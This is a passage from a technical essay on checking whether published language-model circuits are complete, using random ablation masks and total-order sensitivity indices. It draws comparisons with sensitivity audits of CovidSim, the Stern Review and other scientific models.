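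A check on a published circuit should therefore start with the replacement used to find it. For the indirect object circuit, that is the mean over sentences with three unrelated names. Zeroing would also remove the signal that a name comes next, so heads that supply this signal would get high indices and look like omissions, even though the circuit was never meant to include them. Repeating the analysis with a second replacement would show which high indices depend on the first.

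### How many other components should the masks remove?

At p = 0.5, a mask removes on average 72 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The remaining heads read a residual stream unlike any that ordinary text produces, so much of the variance may come from the model breaking down.

An extreme case shows how this would distort the index. Suppose the score is 1 if at least 72 of the 144 heads remain, whichever they are, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, removing a given head changes the score in about 6.7% of masks, so every head has a total-order index of 0.067. A researcher using the 0.01 cutoff would keep them all, though none has a specific role in the task. At p = 0.9, masks keep about 130 heads on average and almost never fall below 72, so this source of variance disappears.

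Real models presumably degrade more gradually, and "broken" is hard to define. Li and Janson point out that the value of almost any neuron can be inferred from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly every ablation, even a single one, therefore produces a combination of activations that the model never computes on its own. Many of these combinations are harmless because the replacement affects later layers much as the original would. The worrying cases are those where later layers process the replacement as real information about the prompt.

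Such disturbances can occur even when the overall effect is small. Khemais also trained five small transformers on a synthetic task and ablated components in two or more layers at once. The interaction has a within-layer part and a between-layer part. Across 1,440 measurements, the median size was 0.31 logits for the within-layer part and 0.59 for the between-layer part, but the median total was 0.30 because the two parts often partly cancelled.

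These are good reasons to choose a high keep probability, since the results then concern a model close to the one people use. The cost is a weaker signal from backups. In the limit, the index loses its purpose altogether. As p approaches 1, almost every mask removes either nothing or one component, and the total-order index approaches

S_Tᵢ → dᵢ² / Σ dⱼ²,

where each d is an ordinary single-ablation effect and at least one of them is not zero. An idle backup then gets an index of zero. The index at very high p is just a rescaled version of the test it was supposed to check.

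The variance decomposition requires components to be ablated independently, but their keep probabilities can differ. The mask formula then uses each component's own p and q. For example, a researcher could ablate each of the three name movers half the time and every other head 5% of the time. A mask would then remove between eight and nine heads on average, and one mask in eight would remove all three name movers. At a uniform p = 0.5, all three are removed just as often, but alongside about 70 other heads.

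Like CoAx, this design needs a guess about which components have backups. A researcher without one can compute the index at several uniform values of p and compare the results. A head whose index is high only when half the model is missing is a weaker candidate for the circuit than one whose index is high at p = 0.9. The average score under the masks is worth reporting at each setting, because an average logit difference near zero suggests that the model has mostly lost the ability to do the task.

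### Why independent masks matter

In an ordinary run, every activation comes from the same prompt, so activations vary together. Suppose two heads always write the same number, and the output depends only on the first. With the heads' outputs as the factors, each head has a first-order index of 1, because the output can be predicted from either number. Each also has a total-order index of 0, because knowing the other head's number leaves no uncertainty about the output. The total-order index is smaller than the first-order index, which cannot happen with independent factors. Because a neuron's activation can largely be predicted from those of its neighbours, an analysis of natural activations would give nearly every neuron a total-order index close to zero.

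Random masks avoid this problem because the factors are the coin tosses that set the mask. The heads still affect one another, but those effects are part of the function that maps a mask to a score, and the decomposition works for any such function.

A researcher can lose this advantage by accident. Removing exactly ten heads in every run makes the mask entries dependent, because keeping one head makes it more likely that the others are missing. Discarding masks under which the model fails also makes the entries dependent. In the OR pair, discarding the mask that removes both components leaves three masks that all give the right answer. The output then no longer varies, so the analysis can't detect that each component backs up the other.

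If the factors must be dependent, there are other ways to divide the variance, such as Shapley effects, which still add up to 1. In the example of the two identical heads, each head gets 1/2 even though the output does not use the second one. A positive Shapley effect therefore no longer shows that a component affects the output.

Two papers from 2026 extend the variance decomposition itself, which statisticians call functional ANOVA, to dependent factors. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous factors. It requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with any function of a smaller subset of its factors, so the term for A and B together contains nothing that either could predict alone. But A's own term may be correlated with B's. When it is, their variances no longer add up to the total, and part of the variance belongs to pairs of terms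 jointly. The method recovers the classical decomposition when the factors are independent.

It also assumes that every combination of values within the factors' ranges has a probability density above some positive minimum. Natural activations come close to violating this, because one neuron's value rules out most values of its neighbours.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) allows any form of dependence among factors with a finite number of settings, which would cover the entries of a mask, but the answer may not be unique. If A and B are always kept or ablated together, a researcher can credit all their influence to A, or all of it to B, and both versions satisfy the conditions. The answer is guaranteed to be unique when every combination of settings can occur, but discarding masks rules some combinations out.

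Solving for every term is also practical only up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 components that are each kept or ablated. Beyond that, the method can still separate single-factor effects from a remainder, but the remainder combines all the interactions, so the method does not give total-order indices. Independent masks are simpler and more informative here, so a circuit researcher has little reason to give them up.

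### Averaging over prompts

A component might add 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtract 1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, so a researcher who averages over prompts before squaring will conclude that the component does nothing. Squaring the effect on each prompt before averaging gives 1.

The definition of f(z) used so far, an average logit difference over a fixed set of prompts, has this weakness. The researcher can instead keep the prompts separate by squaring the effect on each prompt before averaging. The denominator can then be either the variance over masks, calculated for each prompt and then averaged, or the variance over masks and prompts together, which treats the prompt as one more random factor. The table adds a second component that always contributes 1 and uses p = 0.5.

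| Method | Index of the component that changes sign | Index of the steady component |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts, then square | 0 | 1 |
| Square first, divide by the average variance over masks | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Square first, treat the prompt as a factor | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last version, the prompt has a total-order index of 2/3, because the score depends on which kind of prompt the model receives.

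Averaging over prompts before squaring also dilutes components that matter only on some prompts, just as the first-order index understates a backup that matters in few masks. Squaring first is safer for a completeness check because it finds every component that averaging first does, and some that averaging first misses. It needs no extra model runs, only a record of each prompt's score. Averaging first is appropriate if the only question is whether average performance is preserved.

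The same issue affects standard gradient methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes these methods as averaging each edge's score over the prompts, then keeping the edges with the largest absolute averages. An edge that helps on one kind of sentence and hurts on another can therefore drop out of the circuit.

Calculating a separate index for each prompt and averaging the results has its own danger. Wu and colleagues looked at why a circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on individual prompts. Their measure is

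unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in output) / (full model's change in output)|,

where the change is from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the full model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the unfaithfulness is 4, though the two differ by just 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model's output changed little, and they consider this kind of variation mostly harmless. An index for a single prompt also has a denominator that can be close to zero. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing avoids giving such prompts too much weight.

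### How much do circuits change with the data?

Several studies have repeated circuit discovery on different prompts, though none used total-order indices. Most measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each. Their tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and completing year ranges. "Error" in the table is how often the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

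| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same dataset with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generate new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means about 88%. Resampling surprisingly did worst, even though two resampled datasets share many prompts. The higher error in those runs suggests the circuits were poor to begin with. The paraphrasing row also leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the three averages do not cover the same tasks.

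Méloux and colleagues also changed the replacement value while holding the rest of the method fixed. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared circuits found with an overall mean and with a separate mean for each token position. On year ranges, the two circuits had 28 and 33 edges and shared 14. On indirect object identification, they had seven and six edges and shared two. But on subject–verb agreement, a 24-edge circuit found with the overall mean lay entirely within a 25-edge circuit found by patching. The indirect object circuits are weak evidence about the model's mechanism, because every version disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Still, the results show that the replacement value can change the circuit greatly on one task and hardly at all on another.

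Some of the instability comes from the discovery method. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path from corrupted to clean input by the total change in an activation. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of ten steps, when the gradient is 2, and the gradient is 0 in the other nine. CEAP gives a score of 2, which is the true effect, while EAP-IG gives 0.2. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits from different sets overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

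Better scoring did not remove the differences between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Similar patterns appeared on two other tasks and in a second model, and training models to be sparse did not clearly reduce the differences. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues found high overlap after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could hide such groups, and did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

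The interchangeable copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found came from prompts grouped by how common their tokens were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, but edges found in only one band helped on the others, and repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. These results are a reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' conclusion that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible because the task can appear in countless templates.

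The method could detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to use different components for two rules and, using the same procedure, found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Their test of frequency bands could still miss advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

They also found that the unit of ablation affects accuracy, which rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit instead of only the edges that the search selected. An index for heads therefore measures something different from an index for edges, even when the circuits look alike on a diagram.

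Joint ablations could help decide what the template differences mean, though nobody seems to have run this test. If a model has two interchangeable routes and the search picks one of them for each template, components on both routes should have high total-order indices on both templates. If the model instead uses a different route for each template, each component should have a high index on the template that uses its route and a low one on the other.

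### What should a report of an index include?

To let someone else reproduce a total-order index, a researcher would need to state:

- the components and the token positions at which the masks ablate them, and whether each mask entry controls a whole component or a single edge;
- the replacement value, the prompts that supply it, whether it varies by token position, and whether paired runs share donors;
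- the keep probability of each component, the number of masks, and any rule for discarding masks;
- the prompts, including how many come from each template and how the researcher chose them;
- the output measure, since a logit difference and a right-or-wrong score can give different interactions;
- whether squaring comes before or after averaging over prompts, and which variance is in the denominator;
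- the estimator and its confidence intervals, which should resample the prompts as well as the masks if the claim extends beyond the prompts tested;
- the average score and its variance under the masks, alongside the full model's score.

The raw score for every mask and prompt would be even more useful, because other researchers could then change the order of averaging, split the results by template or reweight the masks to a nearby keep probability without running the model again. They would still need new runs to test a different replacement value.

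## What do audits of scientific models teach about such checks?

Scientific modellers have audited simulators for decades, and many still change one factor at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little this tests.

Suppose that three factors each range from 0 to 1, so that their possible combinations form a cube. An analyst starts at the centre and moves one factor at a time to its lowest or highest value. Each move ends in the middle of a face and never reaches a corner. These endpoints lie on a sphere that just touches the faces and fills 52% of the cube. With ten factors, the equivalent sphere fills only about 0.25% of the space. These fractions overstate the coverage, because the analyst tests only a few points on the sphere. The smallest convex solid that contains those points fills a sixth of the cube for three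 factors and one part in 3.6 million of the space for ten.

Every mask, including the intact model, is a corner of a hypercube with one dimension per head, so no mask lies at the centre or in the middle of a face. Ablating GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time, and also testing the intact model, covers 145 of the 2¹⁴⁴ possible masks.

Coverage alone is a weak argument for random masks, though. A global analysis with 145,000 masks still tests only about one in 10³⁸ possible masks. Where the tested masks lie matters more. A single ablation is one change from the intact model, while a random mask at p = 0.5 is about 72 changes away. In an OR pair, for example, single ablations miss the only mask in which the answer fails, the one that ablates both components.

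### How common is one-at-a-time analysis?

For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They found about 6,000 and selected the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, which came to 324 papers because some belonged to several areas. They discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor, leaving 280.

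For each paper, they recorded:

- whether it measured how much the output varies (uncertainty analysis), and whether it did so globally or one factor at a time;
- whether it measured which factors cause the variation (sensitivity analysis), and by which of the two approaches;
- whether it was mainly about a method or about a particular model;
- whether the model was linear, nonlinear or unclear.

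They defined "global" generously, counting simple scatterplots of random runs as well as Morris screening, which changes one factor at a time but from many starting points.

By this definition, 41% of the sensitivity analyses were global and 34% were one-at-a-time. The other 25% were unclear or missing. The abstract gives 42% for one-at-a-time analysis, which matches the share in the paper's table of subject areas when unclear cases are excluded, but that table counts a paper once for each of its subjects.

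Changing one factor at a time is adequate for a linear model, but only about 7% of the models were clearly linear. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, the 2017 preprint by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, gives the counts behind the main conclusion. In 57 papers, the modellers changed one factor at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, either the method or the model's linearity was unclear. The share of flawed papers is therefore 20% if the unclear ones count as sound, 37% if they are left out, and 65% if they count as flawed. The published version's conclusion overstates the result by describing the 65% as papers that changed one factor at a time.

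The title is also stronger than the evidence supports. The reviewers showed that many methods were inadequate, but they did not repeat any of the analyses with a global method, so they did not show how many conclusions would have changed.

Some of the reviewers' explanations for the habit of varying one factor at a time also apply to circuit research. The results are easy to interpret because only one thing has changed, and researchers tend to copy methods from highly cited papers. Changing many factors together is also more likely to crash a simulator. The reviewers count this as an advantage of global analysis, because a crash often exposes a bug. A language model can fail with half its heads removed even if nothing is wrong with it, so a circuit researcher learns less from the failure.

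### The CovidSim epidemic code

CovidSim simulates the spread of Covid-19 among individuals in homes, schools and workplaces. Imperial College London developed the code, and in March 2020 the British government switched from a herd immunity policy to suppression partly because of its forecasts. In 2021, a team from other institutions published an audit of the code, carried out with advice from the developers.

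CovidSim had 940 parameters, but many, such as the vaccination settings, were not used in the Covid forecasts. The auditors tested 60, in three groups covering interventions, the disease and geography. They kept the 19 that their sampling method selected at least once, and gave each a range based on data or expert judgement.

Testing only three values of each parameter in every combination would have taken over a billion runs. The auditors instead used adaptive sampling, with 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios. The method has four steps:

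1. Run the simulator with every parameter at its central value.
2. Try new values of individual parameters, and compare each result with the prediction of a polynomial fitted to the earlier runs.
3. Keep the values for which the prediction was furthest off, and update the polynomial.
4. Repeat until the runs are used up, trying a combination of parameters only after accepting each of them separately.

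The final polynomial gives the sensitivity indices without any more runs.

Three parameters explained about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people began to isolate. The first-order indices of all 19 parameters added up to a little under 80% in the stricter scenario and about 90% in the other, so interactions between parameters explained roughly 10% to 20% of the variance.

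With its standard settings, the code predicted about 9,500 deaths in the stricter scenario. When the auditors varied the parameters across their ranges, the average forecast was almost double that, and a long tail of unlikely outcomes reached five to six times Imperial's original forecast. Even so, neither scenario's range of forecasts matched the actual number of deaths. The auditors concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, because the choice of scenario and the structure of the model were also uncertain.

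The audit's adaptive sampling needs few runs, but it is badly suited to finding hidden backups in circuits. If two parameters matter only in combination, changing either one alone from its central value has no effect, so the method doesn't study either of them further. A version for circuits that started from the intact model would skip both members of an OR pair. The audit is good evidence that the three leading parameters mattered, but much weaker evidence that the others didn't, especially the 880 that the auditors never varied.

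### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review was a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of a permanent 5% to 20% loss in consumption per person worldwide, as *Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change* recounts. Much of the damage would occur far in the future, so the estimate depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. In a simple model, the rate is

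r = ηg + δ,

where g is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter η sets how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people, and δ is the discount for lying in the future at all. Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, identified δ as the crucial parameter.

The Review used η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, while some critics preferred values closer to η = 2 and δ = 1.5%. If consumption grows by 1.3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $25 today under the Review's values and about $2 under the critics'.

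Dietz and Stern (2008) replied to such critics in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*. They recalculated the cost of climate change with each set of values, once using a best guess for the climate and economy, and once using a wide range of possible outcomes with extra weight on the worst.

| Values of η and δ | Ignoring risk | Including risk |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' | 0.6% | 1.1% |
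| Review's | 3.5% | 10.9% |

From the critics' position, including risk adds only 0.5 percentage points, and changing the discounting adds 2.9. Changing both adds 10.3, so the interaction accounts for 6.9 points, or two-thirds of the gap. From the Review's position, ignoring risk removes 7.4 points. The two sides could therefore reach very different views of how much risk matters if each varied one factor at a time from its own baseline. If the four cases are equally likely, discounting has a total-order index of 0.77 and risk has one of 0.41.

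In 2010, Saltelli and D'Hombres criticised both the Review and its opponents for not doing a rigorous sensitivity analysis with a proper statistical design, as Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) recall in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*. Both sides had also taken very uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value in calculations covering two centuries. Both sides therefore appeared to be using models to support positions they already held.

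Dietz and Stern had not seen this critique when they wrote their reply, but the reply contains two possible answers. One is that the Review did not rest mainly on the model. Its central comparison was between the physical risks of climate change and the cost of reducing emissions, estimated at about 1% of global output, give or take three percentage points. The other is that η and δ are ethical choices. With δ = 2%, a person born in 1972 counts twice as much as one born in 2007, and Dietz and Stern doubted that many people would accept this.

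The critique is right that changing assumptions one at a time can't show how they interact, as the fourfold comparison illustrates. But the defence has a point about δ. Drawing it at random would treat a moral disagreement like uncertainty about next month's rainfall, and the 0.77 figure depends on giving both positions equal weight. A circuit researcher faces a similar choice about the keep probability p, which isn't an unknown quantity either. Reporting the results at several values of p is clearer than averaging them. Drawing a new p for each mask would also make the mask entries dependent, since one missing head would suggest a low p and therefore more missing heads.

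### Questioning the analysis itself

Even a well-designed global analysis can't correct a bad choice of factors, ranges or output. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues therefore propose sensitivity auditing, which examines the whole process of building and using a model. It has seven rules for auditors:

1. Check whether anyone is using the model to impress or confuse people.
2. Look for hidden assumptions.
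3. Check whether the modellers have understated the uncertainty in the inputs to get a more definite result.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model transparent enough for others to reproduce its results.
6. Ask whether the model addresses the right problem.
7. Focus on the main question, and explore all the assumptions together.

One of their examples is the safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for nuclear waste in Nevada. The model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but it had cracks. Even a thorough analysis of rates between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year would not have exposed this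 mistake.

In another case, a Dutch institute estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. A later review listed 35 assumptions behind the figure. Its participants ranked them by their likely effect on the result, and the highest-ranked assumptions also had the weakest support. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. The government had asked the institute to assume this, so no analysis of the other inputs could test it.

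Published circuits also contain assumptions of this kind. The analysis behind the indirect object circuit left the MLP layers intact, so masks that cover only attention heads can't show whether an MLP belongs in the circuit. The choice of output can also hide a component. If a head raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, it has no effect on the logit difference under any mask, so its total-order index is exactly zero even if the model can't predict a name without the head.

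The third rule is the most relevant to completeness. A researcher can make a circuit look complete by choosing a very high keep probability, because the indices of idle backups then approach zero. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer, who trusted a conclusion only if it held over a credibly wide range of assumptions and was still precise enough to be useful. A claim of completeness that holds only at p = 0.99 is weak by that standard.

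### When variance is a poor summary

Variance can also be a misleading summary of an output, because a few extreme values can dominate it. If one component changes the score by 10 in 1% of masks and another changes it by 1 in every mask, both have a mean squared effect of 1 and therefore the same total-order index.

Moment-independent indices avoid relying on variance. As Saltelli and colleagues explain, they measure how a factor affects the whole probability distribution of the output. One common version compares the distribution over all runs with the distribution when factor i has a particular value. For an output with a limited number of possible values y, it is

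Mᵢ = ½ · E[Σ |P(y | zᵢ) − P(y)|],

where the sum runs over the values of y and the average is over the states of component i. At p = 0.5, an OR pair gives the right answer 75% of the time. This rises to 100% when A is present and falls to 50% when A is ablated, so M is 0.25 for A.

This index has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the output. If two components each add 1 to the logit difference, they don't interact on that scale. If the researcher converts the logit difference to odds, each component multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a variance analysis shows an interaction, but M is the same on both scales.

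But M can miss the effects that a completeness check is meant to find. Like the first-order index, it measures one component's effect after averaging over the others. An XOR pair gives the right answer half the time whether or not A is present, so M is 0 for A, although A's total-order index is 1. M would also usually rank the component that matters in 1% of masks below the one with a steady effect, because removing the first leaves 99% of outputs unchanged. That ranking is reasonable for describing a model's typical behaviour, but a completeness check also has to find hidden backups, which may matter in only a small share of masks.

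For circuits, it would be simpler to keep the total-order index and also plot the effects used to compute it. The plot would distinguish a rare effect of 10 from a steady effect of 1 and need no further runs.

### How far does the analogy hold?

If a simulator's input ranges are reasonable, the spread of its outputs shows how uncertain the forecast is, and the sensitivity indices show which factors to measure more carefully. The spread of scores under random masks has no such meaning, because ablating a head puts the model in a state it never enters in ordinary use.

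Several uses of sensitivity analysis don't apply to circuits for this reason. The CovidSim auditors compared the relative variation of the inputs and outputs and found that the code amplified it by a factor of two or three. For a mask entry, the relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is √(q/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9. An amplification ratio for a circuit would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of p. The auditors could also compare their forecasts with recorded deaths, but there are no real-world observations of a language model with half its heads removed. Modellers' usual cutoffs for a negligible index, such as 0.01, have no special meaning for circuits either.

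The lessons about interactions still apply to circuit discovery, because they hold whether the variation is real or artificial. Sampling errors, noisy replacements and badly chosen outputs also cause the same problems in circuit discovery and scientific modelling.

Circuit researchers avoid one problem that affects audits of scientific models. Saltelli and colleagues repeat a warning that sensitivity analysis measures how much a parameter matters in the equations, which may describe nature badly. In circuit discovery, the language model is itself the object of study, so when a joint ablation changes its output, the interaction is a fact about that model, although it may not matter when the model is intact.

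### A procedure for checking a published circuit

The following procedure uses the lessons that survive, with the indirect object circuit as the example.

1. **Fix the design before running any masks.** The researcher writes down the output, prompts, replacement values, keep probabilities and cutoff. Here these could be the logit difference, means over sentences with three unrelated names, and p = 0.5 and 0.9. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the settings until the rest of the model looks idle. Saltelli and colleagues compare poor sensitivity analysis with the misuse of p-values, where researchers change an analysis until the result looks significant.

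2. **Include a dummy component.** The simplest is an extra mask entry that controls nothing. With fixed replacement values its index must be exactly zero, and anything else means there is a bug. If each run draws new donor prompts, the dummy's index shows how much noise adds to every score. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* has a similar control, since its analysis includes the simulator's random seed as a factor. A second dummy could be a last-layer head ablated only at an early token, because that output can't reach the final prediction. It is also worth checking that the method finds head 10.2, a known backup. If it doesn't, low scores for other heads mean little.

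3. **Look at the scores before dividing their variance.** If the masks barely change the logit difference, even an index of 0.9 represents a tiny effect. An average score near zero is a warning that the masks have broken the model.

4. **Test everything outside the circuit together.** The researcher starts with a block swap on the 118 outside heads. If their joint index is near zero at both keep probabilities, individual scores are unnecessary. Otherwise, the researcher scores the heads separately.

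5. **Report intervals.** Resampling both masks and prompts gives a 95% interval for each index. In a simulation of blood flow in the heart's arteries, *Analysis identifying minimal governing parameters* required intervals narrower than 10% of the largest index, which took over a million runs for only four inputs. *Convergence, sampling and total order estimator effects on parameter orthogonality* instead increased the sample for a heart model until the index and its interval settled, and chose N = 10,000. For circuits, the researcher should also state in how many masks each head had a noticeable effect, since bootstrap intervals are unreliable for rare effects.

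6. **Follow up high scores with targeted joint ablations.** The researcher ablates the heads that a high-scoring head might replace, such as the three name movers, and checks whether its effect grows. This needs new prompts, because the highest of 118 noisy estimates are likely to be too high. If the head's effect grows and helps to restore the right answer, it is a backup that the circuit omitted. If the head matters only when half the model is missing, or matters just as much on unrelated tasks, there is little reason to add it to the circuit.
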